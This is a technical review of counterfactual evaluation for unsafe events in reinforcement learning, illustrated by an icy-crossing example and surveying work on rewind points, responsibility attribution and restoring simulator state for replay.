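# Counterfactual evaluation of unsafe events in reinforcement learning

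## What is asked when an unsafe event is replayed

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward for what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Researchers have tried it on driving, robot arms and the treatment of hospital patients, all areas where a trained agent can do harm, such as causing a car crash or a patient's death. Counterfactual evaluation is a family of methods for examining such an outcome afterwards. The evaluator goes back to a moment before the harm, replaces the agent's action with another, and estimates whether the harm would still have happened.

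Hart and Knoll (2020), in *Counterfactual Policy Evaluation for Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving*, trained a vehicle to merge onto a highway in a simulator, a program that computes how the traffic moves from one instant to the next. The state describes the world at one moment in enough detail that, together with the action, it determines the next moment, up to chance. In this experiment, the agent used the positions, velocities and angles of its own vehicle and the nearest ones. Each action combined an acceleration with a steering rate. The policy is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. Training adjusted the policy towards merging without a crash, using a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, −10 for a collision, and some smaller terms. An episode is one run from start to end. Here it ended when the vehicle reached its goal, collided or ran out of steps. An unsafe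 event is an outcome that meets a condition the evaluator set in advance, such as a collision. After training, the vehicle still collided in 48% of episodes and reached its goal in only 32%.

A simpler case is easier to calculate with. A vehicle with a learned policy nears a crossing and can either keep its speed or brake. The recorded state contains the vehicle's position and speed and the other traffic, but not the condition of the road surface, and on 20% of approaches there is ice. The chances of a crash are these:

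| Action | On ice (20% of approaches) | On dry road (80%) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Brake | 0.40 | 0.025 | 0.10 |

The last column is a weighted average; for keeping speed it is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.30. In one episode the vehicle kept its speed and crashed, and we want to know whether it would also have crashed if it had braked. The table's 0.10 for braking is too low for this episode, because the crash is evidence of ice.

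### The environment as a function of state, action and noise

Reinforcement learning usually describes an environment by its transition probabilities, which give the chance of each possible next state for each state and action. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022), in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, point out that this description is not enough to answer questions about a single episode. The probabilities give the chance of each next state under a different action, but they can't be used to infer which state would have followed in that episode.

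The remedy is a structural causal model, in which each next state is a fixed function of three inputs:

next state = f(state, action, noise)

All the randomness is now in the background noise, which is everything that affects the outcome but is neither in the recorded state nor chosen by the agent. Once the value of the noise is fixed, a given state and action can lead to only one next state. The sheet of ice counts as noise because the recorded state leaves it out, along with gusts of wind and the exact moment at which another car arrives. A vehicle with a sensor for road friction would have the ice in its state. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) make the general point that the line between state and noise depends on what a given agent can perceive.

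A complete model consists of background variables, variables inside the model, a function for each variable inside the model, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The policy is one of these functions, and it outputs the action. To change an action, the evaluator therefore replaces the policy's function at that moment with a constant, such as "brake", and leaves every other function unchanged.

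Buesing, Weber and colleagues (2018) showed in *Woulda, Coulda, Shoulda* that the usual kind of reinforcement learning environment can always be rewritten in this form, even when the agent sees only part of the state. The rewriting is not unique, because different functions can reproduce the same transition probabilities but imply different answers about what would have happened in a particular episode.

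### Three different questions

"Would braking have been safer?" can mean at least three things, and the answers differ even in this small example.

An evaluator may want to know how likely the event is if the agent takes another action from this state and the noise is drawn anew. This is the fresh-draw probability, called interventional in the literature, and for braking at the crossing it is 0.10. It is usually written P(crash | state, do(brake)), where "do" marks an action that someone imposes rather than merely observes. The distinction matters when the data come from drivers who know more than the record contains. Suppose human drivers can see the ice and brake only when it is there. In their logs, 40% of the approaches with braking and 15% of those without would end in a crash, so braking would look dangerous even though it lowers the risk on both surfaces.

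The evaluator may instead want to know the counterfactual probability, which is the chance that the event would have happened in this same episode under another action, given everything that did happen in it. The imagined vehicle brakes on the same road as the real one, whatever its surface was. Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the two questions with a braking car. Before the fact, the question is whether braking hard will avoid an accident, and afterwards it is whether the hard braking prevented one.

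Finally, the policy's average accident rate is the share of all episodes that end in the event when the policy runs normally, so it does not describe any particular state or episode. A policy that keeps its speed on half its approaches and brakes on the other half, regardless of ice, crashes on 20% of all approaches. Off-policy evaluation estimates such averages from data recorded under a different policy.

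The fresh-draw and counterfactual probabilities can use the same function f. In *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026), a proposal for robot arms that has no experimental results yet, they differ only in the noise distribution. The fresh draw uses the distribution given what was known before the action, while the counterfactual also conditions on the outcome.

### Inferring the noise, changing the action, predicting

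The standard procedure for evaluating a counterfactual has three steps, which Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, calls abduction, action and prediction. In his temporal metaphor, we first explain the past in light of the evidence, then bend history just enough to fit the hypothesis, and finally predict what happens next. The steps apply to the crash at the crossing as follows.

1. Infer the noise. Ice together with a crash at speed has probability 0.2 × 0.90 = 0.18, and dry road together with a crash 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.12. Given the crash, the probability of ice is therefore 0.18 / 0.30 = 0.60, three times what it was before.
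2. Change the action. The evaluator replaces "keep speed" with "brake". The probability of ice stays at 0.60, because the evaluator imposed the braking and so learns nothing from it about the road.
3. Predict. The chance of a crash under braking is now 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.25.

Braking would therefore have averted this crash with probability 0.75, compared with 0.90 from the table alone. The evaluator uses the crash only in the first step, as evidence about the road. The evaluator then leaves the outcome open, because holding it fixed would assume that braking could not have prevented the crash.

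If the vehicle instead keeps its speed and crosses safely, the same calculation puts the probability of ice at 0.02 / 0.70, or about 3%, and the probability that braking would have led to a crash at about 0.036. Weighting the two answers by how often each kind of episode occurs gives 0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.036 = 0.10, so the original figure of 0.10 is correct as an average over episodes with and without ice. Buesing and colleagues prove that, in general, counterfactual probabilities averaged over episodes as the model produces them equal the fresh-draw probability.

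The 0.25 assumes that, apart from the ice, whatever went wrong at speed had no bearing on what would have gone wrong under braking. The calculation infers the ice from the crash but draws all the other noise afresh. That assumption is doubtful for some of the noise. A gust that pushed the vehicle towards another car, for example, would presumably have blown whether or not the vehicle braked. If other chance events would also have been the same under both actions, the right answer for this episode is some other number, which the probabilities in the table do not determine. Yang and colleagues make a similar split for a robot's second attempt at a failed task. They keep the inferred values of lasting properties such as mass and friction but redraw passing disturbances. This is clearly right for a second attempt, but it only approximates what would have happened the first time.

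Ignoring the recorded outcome can make a counterfactual evaluation much less accurate. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tests two driving world models, neural networks that generate video of what a car's camera would record after a given manoeuvre. In the clearest cases, a car pulls out of a side street during the recorded episode, and the models have to show what would have happened if their own vehicle had accelerated or braked. Given only the footage from before the car appeared, they tended to produce a fluent video without it. The cases came from the CARLA driving simulator, so the researchers could rerun each one with the other manoeuvre and compare. On a scale where 1 is that rerun and 0 is a rerun in which the event never occurs, the models scored 0.38 and 0.31 over 186 cases. When the researchers carried over information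 from the later footage, the models scored 0.70 and 0.67. The other road users followed fixed scripts, so these figures apply only to the first second or so, before real drivers would have reacted.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) describes a comparable gap in planning. For example, when an unseen current pushes a boat off course, the task is to find the action that would have reached the goal in that same current. A planner with the true simulator but no knowledge of the outcome found such an action in 14–23% of events, while a learned model that used the observed outcome did so in 35–69%. Even a perfect answer to the fresh-draw question can therefore be a poor answer about a single episode.

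### Where the approach came from

Pearl traces structural models to the econometrics of the 1940s and 1950s. Balke and Pearl's *Counterfactual Probabilities* (1994) gave methods for computing the probability of a counterfactual, with fault diagnosis and legal liability among the intended uses. Davis (2001), in *Using Bayesian Networks to Identify the Causal Effect of Speeding*, applied the three steps to eight real collisions between cars and pedestrians on roads with a limit of 60 km/h. From skid marks, the distance the pedestrian was thrown and the severity of the injury, Davis inferred each car's speed, its distance from the pedestrian when the driver noticed the danger, the driver's reaction time and the friction of the road. He then set the speed to 60 km/h, kept the rest as inferred, and computed the probability that the car would have stopped in time. It ranged from 0.03, for a driver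 who was probably not speeding, to 0.76. The eight probabilities add up to 3.8, the expected number of these collisions that obeying the limit would have prevented. These figures are credible because the mechanics of braking are well understood, whereas a learned model of an environment is rarely based on mechanisms understood that well.

Buesing and colleagues brought the procedure into reinforcement learning and used it to improve policies from logged episodes. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, extended it to environments with random transitions and tried it on simulated sepsis patients. Hart and Knoll use the term "counterfactual policy evaluation" for a different procedure, which changes the behaviour of the other vehicles rather than the agent's own action and runs forward from the present. More recently, the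 approach has spread to agents built on language models. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) treats a run of such an agent as a structural causal model, changes one step, and reruns what follows many times to obtain a distribution of outcomes.

### Deployment, debugging and blame

Whether to deploy a policy depends mainly on its average accident rate. The probability of 0.25 shouldn't be used to forecast that rate, because the chance of ice on the next approach to some other crossing is 20% again. For a car that comes down the same road a minute later, 0.25 is the right forecast, because any ice is probably still there. The average doesn't show who is harmed, though, and two policies with equal death rates can differ completely in who dies. Oberst and Sontag imagine a hospital that is considering a learned treatment policy and wonders whether it would have killed patients who lived under their physicians.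 Oberst and Sontag break the average difference between the policies down into single episodes, so that physicians can review the ones where the projected outcomes differ most.

Debugging starts from the counterfactual probability because a bad decision and bad luck can lead to the same crash. *MAGMA-GEN* (2026) describes this ambiguity for agents whose valid actions may still fail in execution, since the agent observes only the failure. Yang and colleagues propose measuring how much better the best alternative would have done in the inferred circumstances. If it would have done no better, no choice of action could have helped.

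But a counterfactual is a poor guide to fixing the policy. Suppose the vehicle could also swerve, and swerving leads to a crash with probability 0.10 on ice and 0.45 on dry road. After the crash at speed, the three steps give swerving a crash probability of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.24, slightly better than braking. On a fresh approach the probability is 0.38, the worst of the three actions. A developer who trained the policy to do whatever would have worked best in hindsight would teach it to swerve, which would cause more crashes. The agent cannot see the ice, so the right action in that state depends on the fresh-draw probabilities. Similarly, *CounterPlay* (2026), which retries failed drives from an earlier state, checks whether a successful retry succeeds again with fresh randomness.

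Blame concerns a single event, so the counterfactual probability is the natural quantity for assessing it. Oberst and Sontag note that fault in a medical malpractice case depends on a "but for" test, which asks whether the patient would have escaped injury if the clinicians had met the standard of care. If the court's threshold is "more probable than not", a probability of 0.75 that braking would have averted the crash passes the test. Passing it establishes causation at most. Triantafyllou and colleagues stress that but-for causes do not always agree with intuition, especially where several agents respond to one another. In their experiments with a card game, correcting for two such anomalies changed the agents' degrees of responsibility by up to 50–112% in total, depending on the attribution method. Blame also depends on what the agent could have known, which the fresh-draw figures reflect.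 Before anybody knew about the ice, keeping speed was the worse choice, with a crash probability of 0.30 compared with 0.10 for braking.

The questions are easy to confuse. Suppose an evaluator reruns the crossing with fresh noise and the same action, and the crash disappears in 70% of the branches. An evaluator who also changed the action, and compared the result with the original crash, would credit the new action with some of the improvement due to the fresh noise.

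*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) shows how replay can mislead, using a chain of four steps. One step retrieves information at random, a later step usually acts on it, and the other two have no influence on the outcome. Mahale redrew each step in turn and compared the result with the original run. When every later step also got fresh noise, the first of the two useless steps scored −0.50, the same as the retrieval, because redrawing it also redrew the retrieval. When the later steps kept their original noise, the useless step scored zero and the retrieval still scored −0.50. But a score of zero doesn't prove that a step had no influence. On about one run in ten the retrieval also scored zero, because its direct effect and its effect through the later step cancelled out. Mahale concludes that anyone who reports which step caused an outcome has to state which question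 they answered, the one with fresh noise or the one with the original noise.

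## Defining the unsafe event, the state to return to and the actions to compare

The figures for the icy crossing depend on three unexamined choices in the example: what counts as a crash, which moment the evaluator returns to, and what the vehicle does instead. Changing these choices can change whether the same crash is judged avoidable.

### A test for the event

The evaluator should write down the test for the event before running anything and apply it unchanged to every branch. If "crash" means a collision with the car that the vehicle originally hit, a branch in which the vehicle brakes and the car behind runs into it would count as safe.

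A robot can break a safety rule and still complete its task, or fail the task without breaking a rule. *EAST* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks safety and task completion separately when testing learned policies for robot arms in simulation. It injects faults, such as a shifted object or a delayed arm, into six tasks and checks each run against safety rules fixed beforehand, such as keeping the arm a minimum distance from some object. A single breach makes the whole run unsafe. Each attempted run gets exactly one of six outcomes. The last column translates them to the crossing, with ice as the injected fault.

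| Outcome | Meaning | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure error | An outside failure prevents any conclusion | The computer running the simulator fails |
| Invalid test | Nothing reliable shows that the fault occurred, or records needed for the verdict are missing | The log does not show whether there was ice |
| Valid, not triggered | The fault occurred, but the policy never met the hazard | The vehicle reaches its goal by another road |
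| Valid, non-safety failure | The policy failed at the task but broke no safety rule | The vehicle gets stuck behind a parked van before the ice |
| Valid, defended | The policy met the hazard and handled it safely | The vehicle slows down on the ice and hits nothing |
| Valid, safety failure | The policy met the hazard and broke a safety rule | The vehicle slides into another car |

In the main comparison, 515 of 600 attempts produced valid tests, of which 182 were safety failures. The robot finished its task in 82 of those 182 runs, so an evaluator who looked only at task success would have missed 45% of the safety failures. In one such run, the robot released a container too far from the centre of its plate and then completed the task. Counting every task failure as a safety violation would also be wrong, because in a separate check with 1,600 injected faults, 370 runs failed at the task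 without breaking any safety rule.

The invalid class is particularly important for replay because a careless evaluator would count a branch that ends early without a crash as a success for the new action. Tian and colleagues treat missing evidence as an invalid test, never as evidence of safety. However, their rules can refer only to what the simulator represents, which excludes long-term effects and anything that requires moral judgement.

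Some tests include fault in the definition of the unsafe event. The driving benchmark in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) counts a collision only if its vehicle is at fault. The vehicle is at fault if it drives into something ahead, but not if it is standing still or is hit from behind. This rule is easy to apply because it needs no replay, but it can give a different answer from the counterfactual comparison. A vehicle that brakes hard for no reason and is hit from behind is not at fault under the rule, even if the collision would not have happened without the braking. For replay, it is therefore better to count every collision as an event and decide fault after comparing the branches.

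### How far back to go

Suppose the vehicle approaches at 15 m/s (54 km/h) and another car is certain to be blocking the crossing. Braking slows the vehicle by 7 m/s every second on a dry road, but by only 1.5 m/s on ice. The stopping distance is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration, which gives 16 m on the dry road and 75 m on ice. Without braking, the vehicle covers these distances in 1.1 and 5 seconds. If the evaluator goes back one second from the collision, braking comes too late on either surface. Going back three seconds is enough on a dry road but not on ice, and six seconds is enough on both.

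If the rewind is much longer, such as a minute, almost any change of action makes the vehicle reach the crossing at a different time, when the other car isn't there. That avoids the crash, but so would setting off late. The developer therefore learns nothing about how the policy handles danger.

In control theory, the viability kernel separates states where it is early enough to avoid failure from states where it is too late. *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the largest set of states from which some action keeps the system inside the set. From any state in the kernel, some sequence of actions therefore avoids failure forever. The paper's example is a hovering spaceship with five possible states, where gravity is stronger near the ground. The spaceship can stay up from the first three states, although only one action works in the third. In the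 fourth it has not crashed yet, but no action can save it, and the fifth is the crash.

If transitions are deterministic, an episode that starts inside the kernel and ends in failure leaves the kernel exactly once. The agent can't return, because any state from which it could do so would belong to the kernel. The latest useful state to rewind to is therefore the last one inside the kernel.

When outcomes depend on chance, the boundary between viable and lost states is a matter of degree. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) defines a state as viable only if the agent can avoid failure with probability one. A vehicle approaching the icy crossing never meets this standard, since braking leads to a crash in 2.5% of cases even on a dry road. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts a state as lost only if failure within a limited time is highly probable whatever the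 agent does. The evaluator then has to choose a time limit and a probability threshold. With a threshold of 20%, the vehicle's state was viable before the fact, when braking had a 10% probability of a crash, but not in hindsight, because the evidence of ice raises that probability to 25%.

Computing the kernel requires an accurate model and scales badly, as Heim and colleagues point out, so evaluators usually look for the boundary by trial. In *XMind*, Guo, Dai and colleagues (2026) do this for a driving agent built on a language model. After a collision in a highway simulator, they work backwards through the agent's recent decisions. At each one they restore the saved state and try the available actions, such as slowing down or changing lane, for four simulated seconds. They stop at the latest decision where some action reliably avoids a collision. They keep the episode only if another action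 there is dangerous, because otherwise the choice at that point did not decide the outcome. When they discard an episode, they don't search further back, because they consider earlier states less connected to the collision. *CounterPlay* instead chooses an earlier state using estimates of the remaining reward that were recorded during the failed run.

### Avoidable collisions at a simulated junction

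Rewinding by a fixed amount is simpler. Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) used this method in *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* to sort collisions into avoidable and unavoidable. They tested a planner, the program that decides how a car drives, in two scenes at a junction without traffic lights. In one scene an oncoming car turned across the tested car's path, and in the other a car came from the side. A third car drove ahead in both.

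The planner followed hand-written rules, and policies trained with reinforcement learning drove the other cars. The researchers selected 50 policies that behaved very differently from one another and, for comparison, 50 that behaved similarly. They ran each policy from 300 starting layouts per scene, so each set of 50 produced 15,000 runs per scene.

After a collision, they rewound the simulation by 2.0 seconds. They based this figure on research into human reaction times, and didn't go back further because a longer rewind might have changed the run completely. They then altered the tested car's behaviour and resumed the simulation. The other drivers' policies also ran again, so those drivers could respond to the change. The simulator was deterministic, so any difference in outcome came from the alteration.

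Nishiyama and colleagues defined two kinds of avoidable failure:

- A collision is a *planner-specific avoidable failure* if, from the rewind point, some other setting of the planner's own parameters ends the run without a failure. The planner had three adjustable parameters, one for its braking and two for the width of the area it watched. An optimisation program tried 100 settings for each collision.
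- A collision is a *generic avoidable failure* if a separate safety policy, put in the planner's place at the rewind point, ends the run without a failure.

The safety policy relies on a threat function, which gives the probability of failure for each state and action:

threat(state, action) = P(failure | start in this state, take this action, then follow a baseline policy)

An action's threat is the probability of the unsafe event over freshly drawn outcomes, assuming a specified baseline policy chooses every later action. At each step, the safety policy takes the action with the lowest threat. In the experiments, it chose from 30 randomly sampled actions, the baseline policy acted entirely at random, and a neural network learned to approximate the threat from simulated runs. Random driving causes more crashes than sensible driving, so these values overestimate the danger. The overestimate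 does no harm as long as the actions are still ranked correctly, because the safety policy uses only the ranking.

The researchers ran this second check only on collisions for which the first had found no remedy. They counted the following:

| Scene | Other drivers | Collisions | Avoidable with other parameters | Avoidable only by the safety policy | Unavoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oncoming car turns | Similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
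| Oncoming car turns | Varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Car from the side | Similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Car from the side | Varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

Of the 511 collisions, 377 (74%) were avoidable. In one of these, the car ahead stopped suddenly while turning a corner, and the tested car braked but then accelerated into it because the area it watched was too narrow. Watching a wider area would have prevented this collision, but the researchers warn that it could also change the planner's behaviour elsewhere.

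The evidence for the "avoidable" label is stronger than the evidence for "unavoidable". For each avoidable collision, there is a run in which it didn't happen, whereas "unavoidable" means only that 100 settings and one imperfect safety policy failed to prevent it. The tested car had a top speed of 2 m/s and could brake at 1 m/s², so it could always stop within two seconds. So in each of the 134 unavoidable cases, either another car would have hit it even if it had stopped, or the search missed a way to avoid the collision. The first kind of case did occur, because one of the other cars sometimes left its lane near the start of the course and headed straight for the tested car.

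An event could also be labelled "avoidable" because a setting succeeded by luck, since all 100 settings started from the same restored state, with the same policies driving the other cars. The label shows that the planner could have escaped, but not that a sensible developer would have chosen that setting.

### What the vehicle does instead

The smallest change an evaluator can make is to replace one action and let the learned policy continue. A crash then counts as avoidable if one different action would have prevented it, with the policy still choosing all the others. This is useful for debugging because it identifies a specific decision, but the policy may undo the correction, much as Nishiyama's planner braked and then accelerated again.

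Suppose that at the crossing, after a moment of imposed braking, the learned policy returns to its old speed half the time, which cancels the benefit. With a 60% probability of ice and all other noise drawn afresh, keeping speed leads to a crash with probability 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.60, compared with 0.25 for braking throughout. Changing only the single action therefore gives a crash probability of about 0.43. Reporting 0.25 would understate this risk, because that figure assumes the vehicle keeps braking.

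Alternatively, the evaluator can replace the policy for the rest of the episode, as Nishiyama and colleagues do with their safety policy. A crash then counts as avoidable if the substitute policy could have avoided it from the same position. This is a good test of whether there is anything to fix, but it doesn't show which of the original actions was the mistake, and more crashes will count as avoidable if the substitute is better.

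With a fixed reference controller, such as full braking, the comparison doesn't depend on how well the substitute was trained. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted pedestrians and stationary cars into recordings of real drives, at points the vehicle would reach 0.5 to 2 seconds later. The vehicles were travelling at 5 to 40 km/h, and the reference was braking at 8 m/s². If a vehicle would otherwise have kept its speed, that braking stops it before a point half a second ahead only at speeds below about 29 km/h, but stops it before a point a full second ahead at all of the speeds tested.

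By this standard, every collision with a pedestrian standing two seconds ahead is avoidable. Yet the six driving models in the study reacted weakly. Their best result for any combination of model, object and distance was with such a pedestrian, and even then 62% of the planned paths were unsafe. Braking could prevent all of these collisions, but the policy would not avoid most of them. A developer needs both figures to know that the fault lies in the policy.

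However, full braking is not always the safest response. Nishiyama and colleagues rejected it as their safety policy because it can cause rear-end collisions. Some work uses full braking for a separate purpose, as a default policy against which to measure harm.

*Teach-to-Crash* (2026), a method for generating collisions in simulation, calculates avoidability from distances instead of using replay. A collision counts as avoidable if, at some moment shortly before it, the vehicle had at least 5 m of free space to the side or enough space ahead to stop with a deceleration of 6.5 m/s². A vehicle at 15 m/s needs about 19 m ahead, including a margin of 1.5 m. On ice the same vehicle needs 75 m, so the test would label many crashes on ice as avoidable even though no braking could have prevented them. The results also depend heavily on the driver. In one set-up, 40% of collisions were avoidable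 with the simulator's built-in driver and 84% with a learned one. A high share of avoidable collisions can therefore mean that a policy gets into situations a better driver would have escaped, and does not by itself show that the scenarios were easy.

It matters whether the evaluator's choice of alternative may depend on facts that the agent could not know. Guo and colleagues test each action under four traffic conditions, one as recorded and three with the other vehicles' motion altered. They call an action recoverable if, in every condition, at least one of two continuation policies avoids a collision. The policy that succeeds may differ between conditions, and an agent on the road would not know in advance which one it needed.

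In the crossing example, the gap between the two standards is large. Evaluated after the crash, always braking has a crash probability of 0.25 and always swerving has 0.24. But an evaluator who may choose swerving on ice and braking on a dry road gets 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.025 = 0.07. A vehicle with an ice sensor could have achieved this lower figure, but it is much too harsh a standard for the vehicle that crashed without one.

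### Whose action to change

A collision usually involves more than one driver, and a different action by any of them might have prevented it. *Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) divides responsibility by constructing alternatives for every stage of the recorded episode and every possible group of agents.

1. They start from the recorded state at that stage.
2. The members of the group take the actions that minimise the probability of a safety violation, while everybody else repeats the recorded action.
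3. From the next stage on, all agents follow the safest joint policy.

This gives a probability of violation for that group at that stage, and the researchers add these probabilities up over the stages. An agent's contribution is its Shapley value, which is the amount by which the sum falls when the agent joins a group, averaged over all the orders in which the agents could join. Dividing each contribution by the total of all the agents' contributions gives degrees of responsibility that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1.

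Niu and colleagues tested the method on three types of crash described by the US road safety agency, which they recreated in the CARLA simulator. In the first, a car hit a pedestrian while another car drove alongside, and the car that hit the pedestrian got a degree of responsibility of 1. In the second, a car making a U-turn collided with a motorcycle. Either could have prevented the collision by stopping, so each got 0.5, while a third vehicle got 0. In the third, a car leaving a petrol station merged into the path of a truck and bore full responsibility. The truck got 0 because the model allowed it only to drive on. If the researchers had let it brake, it might have shared the responsibility, so the choice of permitted actions can determine the result.

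Every move in these experiments succeeded with certainty. The probability of violation is therefore 0 for every group as long as the agents are jointly inside the viability kernel and stay there, and 1 for every group once they have left it, so only the step at which they leave can affect the result. A driver who had been speeding for a minute would bear no responsibility for the speeding if everyone together could still have avoided the crash afterwards. The method also ignores traffic law, as Niu and colleagues acknowledge, which explains why the motorcyclist and the driver who made the U-turn share the responsibility equally.

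Later work deals with crashes that nobody could have ruled out. In *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems*, Mu and Najib (2026) consider two vehicles that approach a snowy junction and are certain to collide because neither brakes. Braking would have failed to stop the first vehicle with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. If both had braked, the probability of a crash would still have been 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12, so Mu and Najib distribute responsibility for only the remaining 0.88.

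They also use the Shapley value. If only the second vehicle brakes, the crash probability is 0.6, and if only the first does, it is 0.2. The first vehicle's failure to brake raises the probability from 0.12 to 0.6 if the second vehicle brakes, and from 0.2 to 1 if it does not. The two increases average 0.64. The same calculation gives the second vehicle 0.24. The first bears more responsibility because its brakes were more likely to work. Applying Niu and colleagues' final step, which makes the degrees add up to 1, would hide the unavoidable 0.12 crash probability. Both methods calculate with fresh-draw probabilities and do not use what the crash reveals about the state of the road.

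*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) uses a stricter standard, under which an agent is responsible only if it had a course of action that guaranteed prevention whatever the others did. Neither vehicle at the snowy junction had one, so neither would be responsible. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) calls an outcome for which no agent is responsible a responsibility gap. The first vehicle's policy is still worth examining, because braking would have cut the probability of a crash from 1 to 0.2 even if the other vehicle had driven straight on.

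## Restoring the state and running the branches

After choosing the event, the rewind point and the alternative actions, the evaluator can run the branches. In a simulator, this takes five steps.

1. Restore the full state at the rewind point, either from a saved copy or by repeating the episode up to there.
2. Check the restoration by running the rest of the episode with the original actions and the original noise. The crash has to happen again.
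3. Run the factual branch, which repeats the original action, and one branch for each alternative.
4. Repeat every branch many times with new random draws.
5. Apply the same test for the event to all the runs, and compare each alternative with the factual branch, not with the original episode.

### What the state has to contain

The evaluator has to restore more than the policy can see. The vehicle's own record at the crossing leaves out the road surface, but the simulator must store the surface to compute how fast the vehicle slows down. Restoring the simulator's full state therefore restores the ice too, so the evaluator doesn't have to infer it from the crash.

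*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) gives an unusually complete list of what to save. Its eight agents (hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft) are trained with reinforcement learning to fight a simulated fire. Each snapshot includes the map of the fire, the agents' positions, water and timers, everything each agent has observed and done, the program's internal records, and the state of the random number generator, which supplies the program's chance events. Omitting an item can change what happens next. For example, aircraft may not drop water next to a ground crew, so restoring the fire but misplacing a crew could allow a drop that the rules would have blocked.

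Evaluators can easily overlook the policy's memory when they restore a state. Many policies carry information from one step to the next, so if the evaluator restores the road but not that memory, the vehicle may react to a car it has not met yet or ignore one it has just seen. *SPROUT* (2026), a training method for language models that write software, avoids this problem by saving the files together with the model's context, the text it works from, after every turn. If the other drivers have memories, the evaluator needs to restore those too.

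Copying only part of the environment can also make the branches interfere with one another. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) describes an agent that changes a database through a running program. Copying only the database leaves the program running with outdated information about the tables, while copying only the program lets changes made in one branch appear in the others.

A saved copy is the most direct way to restore all this. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) copies a whole running computer environment, including the browser's memory, and starts several branches from one copy. Its checks compare what the agent sees before and after restoration, but they can't guarantee that events will then unfold the same way when outside services are involved. *Planarian* (2026) extends the copy to remote data, so that local and remote state go back to the same moment. *SPROUT* forbids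 programs that run in the background, so everything that lasts from one turn to the next is on disk and the computer's memory doesn't need to be copied.

The alternative is to start the episode again and repeat every recorded action up to the rewind point. This needs no saved copy, but it works only if the environment responds exactly the same way the second time.

### Checking the restoration

If replaying the original actions and noise does not reproduce the crash, the branches start from a different situation, and their results do not apply to the episode. Finding the first step where the rerun departs from the record is better than checking only the ending. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026), a safety benchmark for language models that use software tools, stores a hash of the state before and after every step. A hash is a short code computed from the data, and in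 practice any change in the data changes the code. The evaluator reruns the episode and compares the hashes.

In *AndroidFlux*, Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) took 80 episodes in which an agent made a mistake while operating a simulated Android phone, and tried to return to the mistake by repeating the recorded taps and text entries. This worked in 65 cases. In the other 15 the phone ended up in a different state, mainly because earlier tasks had affected its state in the original run. The tasks had originally run one after another, and some menus list apps by most recent use, so when a task runs by itself the apps appear in a different order and a tap in the same place may open the wrong one. For these 15 cases the researchers rebuilt the phone's state by hand, saved a snapshot and adjusted the recorded history where it no longer matched.

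Some variation remained after that. Lim and colleagues ran several agents four times each with the same software, snapshots and seeds (the starting numbers for a random number generator). One agent recovered from 14 to 20 of the 65 mistakes, depending on the run, while two others varied by a single case. Runs can differ because the screen may still be changing when the agent takes a screenshot, some tests of success depend on the clock, and a language model's calculations vary slightly with the other requests its server is handling. For the first agent, a difference of a few cases between two actions would be very weak evidence that their effects differ.

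Two states can also look identical and still differ. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that operate desktop computers, gives the example of a settings file that has changed while the screen looks the same. A restored state therefore passes the paper's test only if the screen matches the original almost exactly and the remaining actions of the original episode still complete the task from there.

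This test makes sense only if the actions reliably lead to the same result. Bang and colleagues therefore repeated each successful episode three times and kept it only if all three repetitions succeeded, which left 64.4% of their cases. For one of the five agents, the filter kept only 227 of 1,277 cases on the main benchmark. This filter would be risky in a study of accidents because it removes the episodes in which chance mattered most, probably including crashes on a road that is only sometimes icy. An evaluator who can restore the random number generator doesn't have to discard these episodes.

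Agents are far too unreliable at undoing their own actions for an evaluation to depend on them to restore the state, even when told to. Bang and colleagues drove agents off course and then let them continue. The agents rarely tried to go back, and the best open-source one succeeded in less than 1% of cases. Explicit instructions to restore a particular earlier state raised the success rate by about 18 percentage points on average.

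Imperfect restorations also caused new mistakes. In one case the cursor was on the right-align button, and the agent clicked it without first selecting any text. In another, a terminal window covered the font menu, and the agent carried on as if the menu were still open. An evaluator who looked only at the outcome would blame these errors on the action under test.

### The factual branch as a placebo

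After restoring the state, the evaluator chooses which noise to keep, and this choice determines what the branches measure. The table gives the crash rates at the crossing when the evaluator keeps the road surface fixed and redraws all other noise.

| Road surface in the branches | Keep speed (factual branch) | Brake | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redrawn for each run | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Restored, and there was ice | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
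| Restored, and it was dry | 0.15 | 0.025 | 0.125 |

The first row is about approaches of this kind in general, and the other two are about this episode. If the evaluator also restores all the other noise, one run per action is enough, because no randomness remains.

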